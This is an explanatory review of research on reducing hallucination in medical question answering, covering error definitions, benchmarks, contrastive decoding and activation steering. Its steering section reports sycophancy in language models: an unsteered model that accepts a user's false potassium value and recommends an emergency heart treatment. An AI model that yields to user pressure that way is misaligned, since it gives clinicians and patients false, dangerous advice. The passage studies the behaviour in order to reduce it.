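# Evidence on methods for reducing hallucination in clinical question answering

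## What counts as a hallucination in a clinical answer, and how it is measured

A hallucination is a fluent statement by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that is false or unsupported by the material it should rest on. Doctors, students and patients now ask these models medical questions, and an invented dose or diagnosis can do real harm. Proposed remedies include changing how the model picks its words, adjusting its internal computations while it writes, giving it documents to answer from, and letting it decline to answer. Some researchers expect stronger models to make most of these remedies unnecessary. Comparing the remedies requires counting errors, and researchers don't agree on which errors to count.

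In an invented case, a doctor gives a model the record of a 34-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis and asks how the patient should start methotrexate, a drug that dampens the immune system. If the model recommends 10 mg every day, the answer is false and dangerous, because patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week and some have died after taking it daily. If it recommends 10 mg once a week and adds that the patient's kidneys are healthy, the remark happens to be true, but the model had no basis for it because the record contains no kidney test. If it recommends 10 mg once a week with folic acid, the advice is acceptable but leaves out that methotrexate can cause miscarriage and severe birth defects, and that the patient needs reliable contraception.

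The daily dose is a factuality error because it does not agree with the best medical knowledge. The remark about the kidneys is a faithfulness error because it does not agree with the documents or patient record that the model received. The missing warning is an omission because a safe answer needed it. For comparing remedies, "hallucination" is most useful as a term for false and unsupported content, with omissions counted separately, because a method that shortens answers can reduce hallucinations while increasing omissions.

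An answer can be faithful to its source and still be false. If a clerk had mistakenly typed "10 mg daily" into the record, a model that repeated the dose would agree with its source but could kill the patient. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, gives a non-clinical example in which a model is asked who holds an office today and copies the previous holder's name from a passage.

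### Definitions and the rates they produce

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) checked 91 papers from five leading conferences with "hallucination" in their titles. Only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. Kim and colleagues want a strict definition, under which a model that answers "I don't know" is expressing uncertainty, not hallucinating. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that the two need to be separated, and four said their own work had done so.

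The widest medical definitions cover all three replies about methotrexate. In their survey *Can We Trust AI Doctors?*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count missing findings and irrelevant additions as hallucinations, along with false statements. In their example, a patient with a cold and a runny nose is told to drink cold water. Both the wrong advice and the lack of any treatment for the runny nose count as hallucinations. The *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) also lists critical clinical omissions as a type of medical hallucination.

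Other teams count omissions separately from hallucinations. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, for example, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors compare model-written consultation notes with the transcripts. A sentence counted as a hallucination if the transcript did not support it. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) counts a claim as a hallucination if the input does not support it or if it is medically false. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025) limits the term to plausible errors, which it divides into impactful and benign. *PeruMedQA* (2025), a test built from Peruvian medical exams, probably has the most unusual definition. It counts a response as a hallucination if it gives no answer or a letter outside the options A to E, whether or not the content is right. One model had a 66% hallucination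 rate by this definition, which measures failure to follow instructions.

The definition of hallucination can change the measured rate severalfold on the same text. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Augnito Research, 2026) tested this on notes that a model wrote from 100 doctor-patient conversations. An automated judge, meaning a language model that grades another model's output, first flagged every claim not explicitly made in the conversation, which gave a mean hallucination rate of 35.2%. The researchers then told the judge to accept paraphrases and reasonable medical inferences, such as a probable ulcer in a patient with burning stomach pain who takes antacids, and gave it medical terminologies to consult. The rate for the same notes fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% from human annotators. However, Augnito is a clinical documentation company with an interest in the lower figure, and the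 judge's and humans' averages could be similar even if they flagged different claims.

The severity threshold makes a comparable difference to the measured rate. In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) put 100 orthodontic questions to five models and found at least one unsupported element in 449 of the 500 answers (89.8%). Most of the unsupported elements were citations that Allaf and Ozcan could not verify. Only 65 answers (13.0%) contained something that could alter a treatment decision. The overall rate ranged from 73% to 100% across models, while the rate of errors that could alter treatment ranged from 10% to 16%, with no statistically significant difference between any two models. Ranking the models by overall rate therefore mostly reflected differences in how they cited sources. The absolute rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because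 45 of the questions mentioned something that does not exist, such as an invented bracket system, and because Allaf and Ozcan set the severity boundaries themselves.

Hallucination rates also depend on the unit counted. Asgari and colleagues found 191 hallucinated sentences among 12,999, a rate of 1.47%, and judged that 84 of them could have changed diagnosis or management if left uncorrected. The sentences came from 450 notes, so up to 42% of the notes could have contained a hallucination. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of an assistant for clinicians in African primary care, reports "fabricated or clinically inaccurate information" in 50 of 1,469 whole responses, or 3.4%. Because one rate counts sentences and the other counts responses, the lower percentage doesn't show that a system is safer. Heydari and Alavi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence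 hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, conclude that the mixture of definitions makes it difficult to estimate how common hallucinations are or how well remedies work. The usable evidence on remedies therefore comes mostly from comparisons within a single study that uses the same questions, definition and unit before and after the change.

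### How a language model produces text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It turns the text so far into lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to the current position. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A procedure called decoding picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

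A language model's knowledge is stored in its parameters, which are numbers set during training and used in every layer. A prompt adds information for one answer only. The basic generation process doesn't check sentences against facts, and once the model writes a wrong drug name, it predicts the rest of the answer from text that includes the error. *The Clinicians’ Guide to Large Language Models* (Roustan and Bastardot, 2025) attributes hallucination to both the training data and this word-by-word generation.

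Decoding usually involves some chance, and a setting called temperature controls how often the model picks a less likely token over the most likely one. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *DAHL*, varied temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 for four small models answering biomedical questions. Accuracy was best between 0.1 and 0.3 and declined only slightly above that, which suggests that random selection explains at most a small part of the errors and that the probabilities themselves are often wrong.

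### Three origins of an error

Huang attributes a wrong answer to one of three causes: the model does not have access to the fact, it does not use evidence it has, or the answer includes an unsupported claim that is not removed.

A fact is unavailable when the training text did not contain it, or contained it too rarely for the model to learn it. For example, if a dosing guideline changed last month, adjusting the model's own probabilities cannot supply the new dose. The natural remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a document collection and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. If the search finds nothing, the safe option left is for the model to abstain, either by declining to answer or by passing the question to a person.

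Adding more evidence will not help when the model ignores what it already has. For instance, it may recommend methotrexate even though the record mentions a pregnancy. One approach to this problem is contrastive decoding, which compares two predictions, such as one made with the record and one without it, and favours words that are more probable in the preferred prediction than in the weaker one. Another is activation steering, which adds a learned direction to the model's activations while it generates the answer. Researchers also use both methods to bring out knowledge that is stored in the model's parameters but missing from its answer.

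An unsupported claim that survives is often a single detail in an otherwise sound answer, such as an invented reference after a correct dose. Checking the finished draft preserves most of the useful work in these cases, because the check can delete or correct that one claim and leave the rest. Huang cautions that a second pass helps only if it draws on information the first pass lacked. A model that rereads its own answer relies on the same memory that produced the mistake, whereas a search can find outside evidence that contradicts it.

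Kim and colleagues distinguish missing knowledge from badly used knowledge by asking the same question in many wordings, without adding hints, and under several instructions and decoding settings. If any version produces the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. The term comes from the trick question about how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, which people answer with "two" even though they know the ark was Noah's. If every version fails and the model never expresses uncertainty, the error is a confabulation. About ten rewordings are enough for a fairly stable label. Kim and colleagues also re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing hallucination. The reduction methods worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations, which remained the hardest to correct even with outside knowledge.

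The test is lenient, though. For the typical semantic illusion, only 17% of the rewordings produced the right answer in one of the two models tested, and 13% in the other. A doctor who asks once cannot know which wording would have worked, and a lucky guess on a multiple-choice question would count as knowledge.

Researchers seem to disagree about remedies largely because they disagree about which cause of hallucination is most common in medicine, and they have often not tested for the cause. In the audit by Kim and colleagues, 15% of the papers concluded that models needed external knowledge, and most of those had never tested whether a different wording, instruction or decoding setting removed the error. The choice of test questions also affects which remedy looks best. Textbook facts that appeared many times in a model's training data leave room for better decoding or steering to help,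 while questions on this year's guidelines favour retrieval. Proponents of stronger models expect more stored knowledge and better use of evidence to reduce every kind of error at once.

A remedy for one kind of error can increase another. Decoding that makes a model rely more on the patient's record will catch the overlooked pregnancy, but it will also make the model more likely to repeat the clerk's mistaken "10 mg daily".

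### What the tests measure

Most medical evaluations of these methods begin with exam questions. MedQA uses multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination, and MedMCQA uses questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training. In PubMedQA, the model reads the abstract of a research paper and answers a question about it with yes, no or maybe. Results on one do not predict results on another. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) reports hallucination rates for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small general model, of 29% on MedQA, 22% on MedMCQA and 21% on the part of PubMedQA that people labelled, but under 2% on the part whose questions a program generated.

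Exam accuracy is only a proxy for fabrication. A model can pick the wrong answer by misjudging two real drugs, without inventing anything, and it can pick the right one by guessing or while giving a made-up justification that nobody grades. The exam also lists the correct answer among the options, so the model never has to supply a dose or a reference itself, as it might in an open question, where it could invent one. Multiple-choice exams also usually give no credit for declining to answer. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) adds that models increasingly reach the ceiling of these tests and sometimes choose correctly when key parts of the question are missing. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) also found flaws in the data, including MedQA items with incomplete information. Higher exam accuracy is therefore decent evidence that a model can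 draw on more medical facts, but weak evidence about what it will make up in free text.

Hallucination detection sets test whether a model can recognise errors. Med-HALT draws on medical exams from several countries and adds tests of recall and trap questions, such as ones whose right answer is "none of the above". *MedHallu* (2025) pairs each correct answer with a false one written by a language model. That model was told to blend the falsehood with real facts and was allowed to cite studies that do not exist. A model that scores well can tell correct answers from false ones, but it may still make such errors in its own writing.

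TruthfulQA is a non-medical test made up of questions that invite common misconceptions. It scores truth separately from informativeness because an answer can be true without being informative. Many decoding and steering methods first showed improvements on this test.

HealthBench comes closer to a consultation. Physicians wrote a list of criteria for each of its 5,000 questions, and an automated judge checks which of them an open-ended answer meets. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how well these lists, known as rubrics, detect dangerous errors. They took a strong model's answers to 500 of the questions, made a copy of each with one error added, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, and had the judge score both versions. They used a paired form of AUROC, the probability that the original outscores its altered copy, with ties counting as half. A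 value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the original always scores higher. HealthBench reached 0.599, and the most common result was a tie.

Twelve clinical reviewers looked at a sample of the planted errors, and in 80% of their reviews they judged that the error would change diagnosis or management. They agreed most firmly about wrong doses and wrong thresholds, which were among the errors the rubrics caught least often. The rubrics probably missed these because a physician who writes criteria in advance cannot foresee which number a model will get wrong. Farrow and colleagues studied planted errors, and natural ones may differ, but their results suggest that a high HealthBench score is a sign that an answer contains what the physicians expected, and much weaker evidence about the rest of its content.

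Automated judges can also check answers claim by claim. In DAHL, Seo and colleagues had one model split long answers into single statements and another, connected to web search, mark each as true or false. They excluded replies such as "I don't know" from the calculation, so a model is not penalized for declining every hard question. The main weakness of this approach is the judge's accuracy. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) had a model compare individual claims with passages from the European heart guidelines, and only 45% to 51% of the claims it rejected were real hallucinations. Two such verifiers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.505 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This many false alarms would matter less if they affected every method under comparison equally, but a remedy that changes the length or wording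 of answers may well change the number of false alarms too.

Researchers check all of these measures against clinicians' ratings. In Asgari and colleagues' study, two doctors read every sentence of a note and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. In *Performance of large language models as an information resource*, which covers a hormonal cause of missed periods, three blinded experts graded the answers and a fourth adjudicated. They had a separate grade for answers that were accurate but incomplete, which would apply to the answer missing the pregnancy warning. Clinician review is slow and expensive, and reviewers do not always agree. When pairs of reviewers judged the errors that Farrow and colleagues had planted, they agreed on 69% of them. Most of the disagreement was over errors such as fabricated evidence and overconfidence, which affect how much a reader trusts an answer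 but not the treatment it recommends.

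## Changing how the model picks its words: decoding methods

Supporters of decoding methods argue that a model has often learned the right fact but still writes the wrong word. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the capital of Washington state. Seattle, the state's largest city, is a probable answer from the model's early layers onwards, while Olympia, the capital, becomes probable only in the later layers. A decoder that favours words whose probability rises in the later layers can pick Olympia without retraining the model or supplying documents. In principle, this could correct many of the errors that Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, where the model answers correctly if the question is worded differently.

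Decoding methods, if they work, have a practical advantage for hospitals because they need no new infrastructure. Dong, Wang and Jin (2026) argue in *Route, Don't Fix* that retrieval, retraining and separate checking models all need new infrastructure that a hospital has to approve separately and that may slow down every answer.

### Greedy decoding, sampling and beam search

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so a token with a probability of 0.2 comes up about one time in five. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At 0.5, for example, a token that was twice as probable as another becomes four times as probable. Two common variants, top-k and top-p sampling, remove unlikely tokens first. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p keeps the smallest set whose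 combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.9.

Beam search follows several partial answers at once and keeps those with the highest total probability. Suppose the first word could be A (probability 0.5) or B (0.4), and the best continuation has a probability of 0.4 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a sequence with probability 0.20. Beam search keeps both first words and finds the sequence that starts with B, which has probability 0.36. However, the beams often converge on nearly identical text, as Zheng, Wu and Zhong (2026) describe in *APCD*, and can then all contain the same early mistake.

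These procedures add no information. *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that temperature affects how freely the decoder samples from the model's probabilities but not what the model knows. This is consistent with Seo and colleagues' finding that temperature had little effect on biomedical questions. *Mind the Gap* (2025) also found that raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 had little effect on how models ranked on clinical questions, although one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-70B, became less accurate.

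A low temperature makes answers more consistent, but this can hide uncertainty. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026), four models repeatedly produced depression scores for simulated patients. Answers flipped between categories in 31.71% of cases at the providers' default settings and in 13.13% at temperature 0. For patients close to the score at which treatment is considered, temperature 0 could put every answer on the same side of that score, with no sign that the case was borderline.

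### Contrasting two predictions

Huang writes the score that contrastive decoding gives each candidate word as

s(w) = a log p₊(w) − b log p₋(w)

where p₊(w) is the probability of word w in the preferred prediction, p₋(w) is its probability in a weaker reference prediction, and a and b are weights. If both weights are 1, the score is the logarithm of the ratio p₊/p₋.

Suppose a model has written "methotrexate 10 mg once a" and must choose the next word. In this invented example, the preferred prediction comes from the last layer and the reference from an earlier one:

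| Next word | Last layer (p₊) | Earlier layer (p₋) | Ratio | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| day | 0.45 | 0.40 | 1.125 | 0.12 |
| week | 0.35 | 0.10 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| decade | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 100 | 4.61 |

Greedy decoding would choose "day", which gives the dangerous dose. The log-ratio is higher for "week" than for "day" because "day" was already probable in the earlier layer, perhaps because so many prescriptions end that way, while "week" gained most of its probability after that layer. If these were the only two candidates, "week" would now have a probability of about 76%.

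In the third row, "decade" has the highest ratio even though the last layer gives it a probability of only 1%. Chuang and colleagues therefore set a plausibility limit, which excludes any word whose last-layer probability is less than a tenth of the top word's. Here the cut-off is 0.045, which removes "decade" and leaves the other two words.

The calculation doesn't depend on which dose is safe. If the probabilities of "day" and "week" were swapped, the same rule would replace a correct weekly dose with a daily one. Huang notes that a rise in a word's probability across layers can mean that the model has brought in a relevant fact or that it is becoming more confident in a mistake.

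### DoLa: an earlier layer as the reference

DoLa ("decoding by contrasting layers") uses an earlier layer of the same model as its reference. It computes word probabilities from earlier layers with the same operation the model normally applies to the last layer. For each new token, it selects the earlier layer whose prediction differs most from the last layer's. Chuang and colleagues based this on an observation about LLaMA-7B, an early open model. When the model named the first Nigerian winner of a Nobel Prize, its predictions for "Wole Soyinka" and "1986" were still changing in the last few layers, while those for words such as "was" and "the" had settled by the middle layers.

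On TruthfulQA's open-ended questions, DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 12 to 17 percentage points in four LLaMA models. Part of this gain came from answering more often. The share of true answers rose by 4 to 12 points in three of the models, but in the model with 33 billion parameters it fell from 62.5% to 56.4%, even though the share that were both true and informative rose from 31.7% to 49.1%. That model declined 38.1% of the questions under ordinary decoding and only 8.2% with DoLa. In a clinic, replacing "I don't know" with an answer that may be false could easily make things worse.

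*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models Via Decoder Layer Skipping* (2026) starts from almost the opposite premise. It identifies the deep layers as the main cause of hallucination and partly skips them. Deep layers may well help with some words and hurt with others, but a decoder would then need to distinguish the two cases, and it can't do that from the size of the change between layers.

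### Context-aware decoding: the missing passage as the reference

Context-aware decoding is meant for models that ignore a passage they have been given. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), who introduced the method in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA a text saying that Argentina had won the football World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many times Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two", partly because its training data was out of date. The method uses the same model's prediction without the passage as its reference. In the general formula, it sets a to 1 + α and b to α, where a larger α gives the passage more influence.

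The method makes models considerably more faithful to their documents. On news summaries by LLaMA-30B, an automatic score for factual consistency with the article rose from 76.8 to 87.8. On a test called NQ-Swap, the share of answers marked correct rose from 9.6% to 37.7%. However, NQ-Swap replaces the true answer in each document with a random name and counts that name as correct, so a model scores higher by following its document even when the document is wrong.

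The same behaviour can produce an outdated dose. Suppose the recommended starting dose of a drug has fallen from 20 mg to 10 mg. The model learned the new dose in training, but the passage comes from the old guideline. Without the passage, the model gives 10 mg a probability of 0.60 and 20 mg a probability of 0.10. With it, the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, so greedy decoding would still choose 10 mg. Context-aware decoding with α = 1, the value that Shi and colleagues used for conflicts between memory and document, scores each dose as 2 log p₊ − log p₋, where p₊ is its probability with the passage and p₋ its probability without it. Because the passage made 20 mg four times as probable, the old dose scores 0.47 against −0.88 for 10 mg, and the decoder writes 20 mg.

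Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, report real cases of this kind. A model correctly dated the normalisation of US-China relations to 1 January 1979. After it received a passage that mentioned a major announcement in 1978, it answered 1978 with both ordinary and context-aware decoding. In another case, the passage supported the model's correct answer, that Michael Gambon took over the role of Dumbledore. Ordinary decoding kept the answer, but context-aware decoding changed it to Richard Harris, who played the role first. This probably happened because context-aware decoding favours words that the passage makes more probable, and "Gambon" was already so probable without the passage that the passage could raise its probability only slightly.

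Tao and Agrawal use the model's prediction without the passage when it matches the prediction with the passage and the model is confident. If the two differ and the model is confident after reading the passage, their method follows the passage. This protects answers from irrelevant text, but a clearly worded old guideline could still override the right dose. The system in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) instead estimates how reliable the passage is for each question and shows the user both sources when it cannot decide. Context-aware decoding seems best suited to tasks such as summarising a patient's record, where the document largely determines the right answer. For treatment questions, its accuracy is limited by the quality of the passage.

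### Tests on medical text

Contrastive methods did poorly in an early medical test. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations of Large Language Models in Medical Information Extraction*, applied eight existing decoding methods to six Chinese tasks, such as listing the symptoms mentioned in a conversation between a doctor and a patient. They fine-tuned two small models, ChatGLM-6B and Qwen-7B-Chat, and scored them with F1, which penalises both missing and invented items. DoLa scored lower than greedy decoding in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and task, in one case with 38.68 against 71.55. Beam search beat greedy decoding in all 12, though usually by less than one point.

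Xu and colleagues also built their own contrastive method, training one extra model to find medical terms and another to classify them, then contrasting the two during decoding. It beat greedy decoding by 0.9 to 2.4 points but required additional training, which decoding methods are supposed to avoid. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models are old, and extracting terms from a text is quite different from answering a medical question.

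In *A Comparative Study of Decoding Strategies in Medical Text Generation*, Presacan, Nik and colleagues (2025) compared 11 decoding strategies on translation, summarisation, question answering, dialogue and image captioning, using 100 samples per task and open models with up to 14 billion parameters. Beam search ranked best on average, and three sampling methods, including top-k and top-p, ranked worst. For question answering, they reported ROUGE, which measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with that of a reference answer. In the model they highlighted, beam search scored 0.420, greedy decoding 0.384, DoLa 0.380 and top-k sampling 0.314.

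These results are weak evidence about hallucination because all the metrics compared the output with reference text, and none measured whether it was true. "10 mg once a day" and "10 mg once a week" share four of their five words, so the wrong dose would score almost as well as the right one. The ranking is also less certain than it looks. Across all tasks, beam search was significantly better than the three worst sampling methods but not greedy decoding, and no two strategies differed significantly within any single task. In *e-Health CSIRO at "Discharge Me!" 2024*, a study of hospital discharge summaries, beam search matched or beat greedy decoding on 1,000 validation samples but could do worse on the final test set.

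Dong and colleagues ran a more recent test on text-only medical questions. Their correction combines a DoLa-style contrast with an extrapolation of how each word's score changes across the later layers. It becomes weaker as the model becomes more certain. They applied it to every question in four benchmarks and compared the results with greedy decoding:

| Benchmark | Llama, 8 billion parameters: greedy → corrected | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters: greedy → corrected |
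|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 50.1% → 60.1% | 62.3% → 61.8% |
| MedHallu | 47.0% → 58.8% | 53.9% → 58.3% |
| MedQA | 57.9% → 58.5% | 66.8% → 0.9% |
| PubMedQA | 77.8% → 78.8% | 52.2% → 32.6% |

In the Llama model, the gains on MedQA and PubMedQA were not statistically significant. Dong and colleagues explain that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, leaves the model almost certain of one option in such exams, so a correction has little effect. DoLa's plausibility limit has the same consequence because it excludes any option less than a tenth as probable as the top one. If one option has a probability of 0.95, all the others are excluded, and decoding cannot change the answer even if it is wrong.

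The correction broke the Qwen model's exam answers. This may be because the model's intermediate layers do not translate well into word probabilities, or because Dong and colleagues had used a smaller Llama model to choose which layers to compare. Zheng and colleagues also found DoLa sensitive to the choice of layers on medical exams, where accuracy stayed near the baseline with one setting and collapsed with another.

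The MedHallu gain is the most encouraging medical result here, but it depends on lenient scoring. Dong and colleagues counted a free-text answer as correct if a program rated its meaning as similar enough to the reference answer. The Qwen model gained 4.4 points even though the correction garbled the later part of its answers, and the researchers attribute that gain to the lenient scoring. The Llama model's gain held at both stricter and looser similarity thresholds, but similarity is weak evidence that a dose or diagnosis is right. Their final system, which decides for each question whether to apply the correction, avoided significant losses on the medical benchmarks by using plain greedy decoding for every clinical question.

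### The objection that side effects explain the gains

Studies of models that describe images suggest that contrastive decoding may improve scores for reasons unrelated to its theory. In these models, the reference prediction usually comes from a damaged input, such as a blurred picture, and the contrast should suppress objects that the model predicts but that are not in the picture. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) attributes the gains to two side effects. The contrast pushes answers in one direction regardless of the picture, and the plausibility limit removes so many unlikely words that sampling behaves much like greedy decoding.

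In *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*, Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested three contrastive methods in three models. In all nine combinations, the contrast raised the scores of hallucinated objects more often than it lowered them. They then replaced the contrast with random noise of similar size and kept the plausibility limit. In one model, the share of captions containing a hallucinated object was 57.4% with ordinary sampling, 57.2% with a common contrastive method, 51.4% with noise and 50.0% with greedy decoding.

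The contrast probably failed because the damaged input still contained most of the relevant information. A simple classifier could detect from the activations whether an object was in the picture almost as well with the damaged input as with the normal one. Subtracting one prediction from the other therefore largely cancelled the useful signal. Adding the same constant for every yes-or-no question gave 86.86% accuracy, which beat greedy decoding (85.49%) and all three contrastive methods.

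This evidence transfers only partly to clinical text. The plausibility limit cannot explain gains over greedy decoding, which Dong and colleagues used as their baseline, because the most probable word always passes the limit. Cancellation is also less of a problem for context-aware decoding because its reference run has no passage. The main risk with that method is a wrong passage. DoLa is more vulnerable to cancellation because an earlier layer may already contain the fact that the contrast is supposed to bring out.

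Shifting answers in one direction could also raise a medical score. The Qwen model in Dong and colleagues' test answered "maybe" to 244 of 500 PubMedQA questions, although "maybe" was correct for only about 10%. Any method that made "maybe" less likely would probably have improved the model's accuracy without improving its medical knowledge. Dong and colleagues did not include a random-noise control, so their gains on TruthfulQA and MedHallu could partly reflect a general disturbance of the model's first choice. Bendre and colleagues recommend such a control for all methods of this kind. Their layer-by-layer analysis covered only one image model and one benchmark, so contrasts may still work better in text.

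Some medical decoders avoid an empty contrast by using outside information. *CCD* (2025) adjusts a radiology model's word choices with predictions from a separate disease classifier. *Ontology-Constrained Generation of Domain-Specific Clinical Summaries* (2024) restricts word choices with an ontology, a structured list of medical concepts and their relations, and reports lower hallucination scores, especially for a small model. These methods can supply information the language model lacks, but they also inherit any errors or gaps in the classifier or ontology.

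Contrastive methods also need access to the model's full word probabilities, and DoLa needs its intermediate layers as well. Tao and Agrawal could not run context-aware decoding on two GPT-5 models because OpenAI's interface does not provide the necessary scores. A hospital that uses a model through such an interface cannot add these methods itself. The text-only medical tests of contrastive decoding described here all used open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they show little about how the methods would work in the strongest current models.

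## Changing the model's internal activations: steering methods

Activation steering changes the numbers passed between a model's layers, before the model computes the probabilities that decoding methods adjust. A simple classifier can often detect from these activations whether an answer is true, even when the model goes on to write a false one. If activations differ between true and false answers, shifting them towards the pattern for true answers should make true answers more likely. Steering does this by adding a vector to the activations, and a few hundred examples can be enough to find the vector's direction. Steering can also address errors that DoLa's plausibility limit prevents it from correcting, because changing the activations can raise the probability that the model gives to the correct dose.

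### How Inference-Time Intervention works

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known steering method, usually called ITI, which changes the output of a few attention heads.

Researchers first collect contrasting pairs, such as a question followed by a true answer and the same question followed by a false one. They run the model on both and record the output of every attention head. For each head, they train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from that head's output alone whether the answer was true. They select for steering only the heads whose probes are most accurate on examples left out of the probes' training.

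Each selected head gets its own direction, which is its average output for true answers minus its average output for false ones, scaled to a length of 1. While the model writes, ITI replaces the head's output h with

h′ = h + α σ v

where v is the direction, σ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and α is a strength that the researchers choose.

Suppose a head's output has only two numbers. The average is (3, 1) for true answers and (1, 1) for false ones, so the direction from false to true is (1, 0). If σ is 0.5 and α is 4, the push is (2, 0), and an output of (1.2, 0.7) becomes (3.2, 0.7). The first number is now close to the average for true answers. The second number, which may carry unrelated information, stays the same.

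Steering has no effect if it is too weak and can damage the answer if it is too strong. Li and colleagues made LLaMA models more truthful on TruthfulQA but found a trade-off with helpfulness. According to figures that Huang collected, their intervention also made LLaMA-7B worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its average prediction error (cross-entropy) rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which means the typical probability it gave to the correct next word fell by about a fifth.

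A more basic problem is that a probe can accurately detect a signal that the model doesn't use. This may be true of some "truth" signals in medical models. *Readable but Not Controllable* could detect errors from the activations, but steering on that signal worked no better than control interventions. The contrasting pairs can also differ in more than truth. If the false answers tend to be more agreeable or more specific, the direction will partly encode agreeableness or specificity. Huang therefore recommends testing paraphrases, matched statements with the labels reversed, and pushes of the same size in random directions.

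ITI's fixed direction may also suit some steps of an answer better than others. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) evaluated ITI on four non-medical reasoning tests with two small models. Accuracy rose in five of the eight combinations of test and model, by at most 3.5 percentage points, and fell slightly in one. The time per token roughly doubled. The paper's alternative recalculates the direction at every step to make the model more confident, and it added only 2% to 6% to the time per token. But increasing confidence is risky in medicine, because a model that is already fairly confident in an outdated dose would become more confident in it.

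### Gated steering of answers about patient records

Basic ITI steers every answer, including those that were already right. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues, 2026) adds detectors, or gates, that apply the steering only when the user's latest message seems to require it. The paper targets hallucination, which it defines as accepting a claim that the patient's record does not support, and sycophancy, which is giving in to pressure from the user.

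In one example, the record gives a normal potassium level of 4.2 mmol/L, but the user insists that it is 6.2. The unsteered model's answer accepts the user's figure and recommends calcium gluconate, an emergency treatment that protects the heart when potassium is dangerously high. The steered model's answer keeps the recorded value and describes the treatment as not indicated.

The researchers prepared three sets of 200 contrasting pairs, one for each behaviour and one for the two combined, and used 140 pairs from each set for training. The two halves of a pair have the same record and question but different endings. For instance, the record lists an allergy to Percocet, and the user asks whether it supports an allergy to naproxen. One ending is a reply that the record does not mention naproxen, and the other is a reply agreeing that the patient is allergic to it.

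After ranking the heads by probe accuracy, Tripathi and colleagues tested the top 48 for hallucination and the top 24 for sycophancy, and kept only those whose removal reduced the behaviour in question. This test partly answers the objection that a probe can read information from a head that the model doesn't use. They then tried a range of steering strengths and chose the smallest that changed the behaviour while keeping the text fluent and medically close to reference answers.

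Their update adds two factors to the ITI formula:

h′ = h + α s ρ(t) σ v

Here s is the gate's reading, from 0 for an ordinary question to 1 for a clear false claim or clear pressure, and ρ(t) makes the push fade after the first few tokens. Each behaviour has its own heads, directions, strength and gate. With invented values of α = 6 and σ = 0.5, a gate reading of 0.9 gives an initial push of 2.7, and a reading of 0.02 gives 0.06. The fading probably weakens the effect only slightly, because once an answer has opened with "The record does not support that", the model predicts the rest from that opening.

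The main test used 200 hospital discharge summaries and two open models, MedGemma-1.5-4B (a small medical model) and Gemma-3-12B (a larger general one). For each summary, the researchers ran three message sequences: one for hallucination, one for sycophancy and one for both. Every sequence began with a neutral question, such as which hospital service was treating the patient. The user then sent four messages pressing the model to accept a wrong answer. The user first contradicted the model, then claimed to have checked the record, then claimed to be completely certain after several checks, and finally attributed the wrong answer to a doctor named in the record.

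Unsteered MedGemma gave way in 570 of the 600 sequences. The table compares the steered and unsteered versions of each model:

| Effect of steering | MedGemma-1.5-4B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Held out longer | 551 | 487 |
| Gave way earlier | 12 | 48 |
| No difference | 37 | 65 |

A steered model that "held out longer" may still have given way at a later message. Even so, steering helped about 46 times as often as it hurt in MedGemma and about 10 times as often in Gemma. The weaker result in Gemma may have come from interference between the two controls. Switching on only one control affected the behaviour targeted by the other more in Gemma than in MedGemma.

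Steering rarely affected ordinary questions. The hallucination gate opened on about 4% of them and the sycophancy gate on about 2%, and steered answers were almost identical to unsteered ones on automatic similarity scores. These scores can miss a change to a single dose, so the low gate rates are more reassuring.

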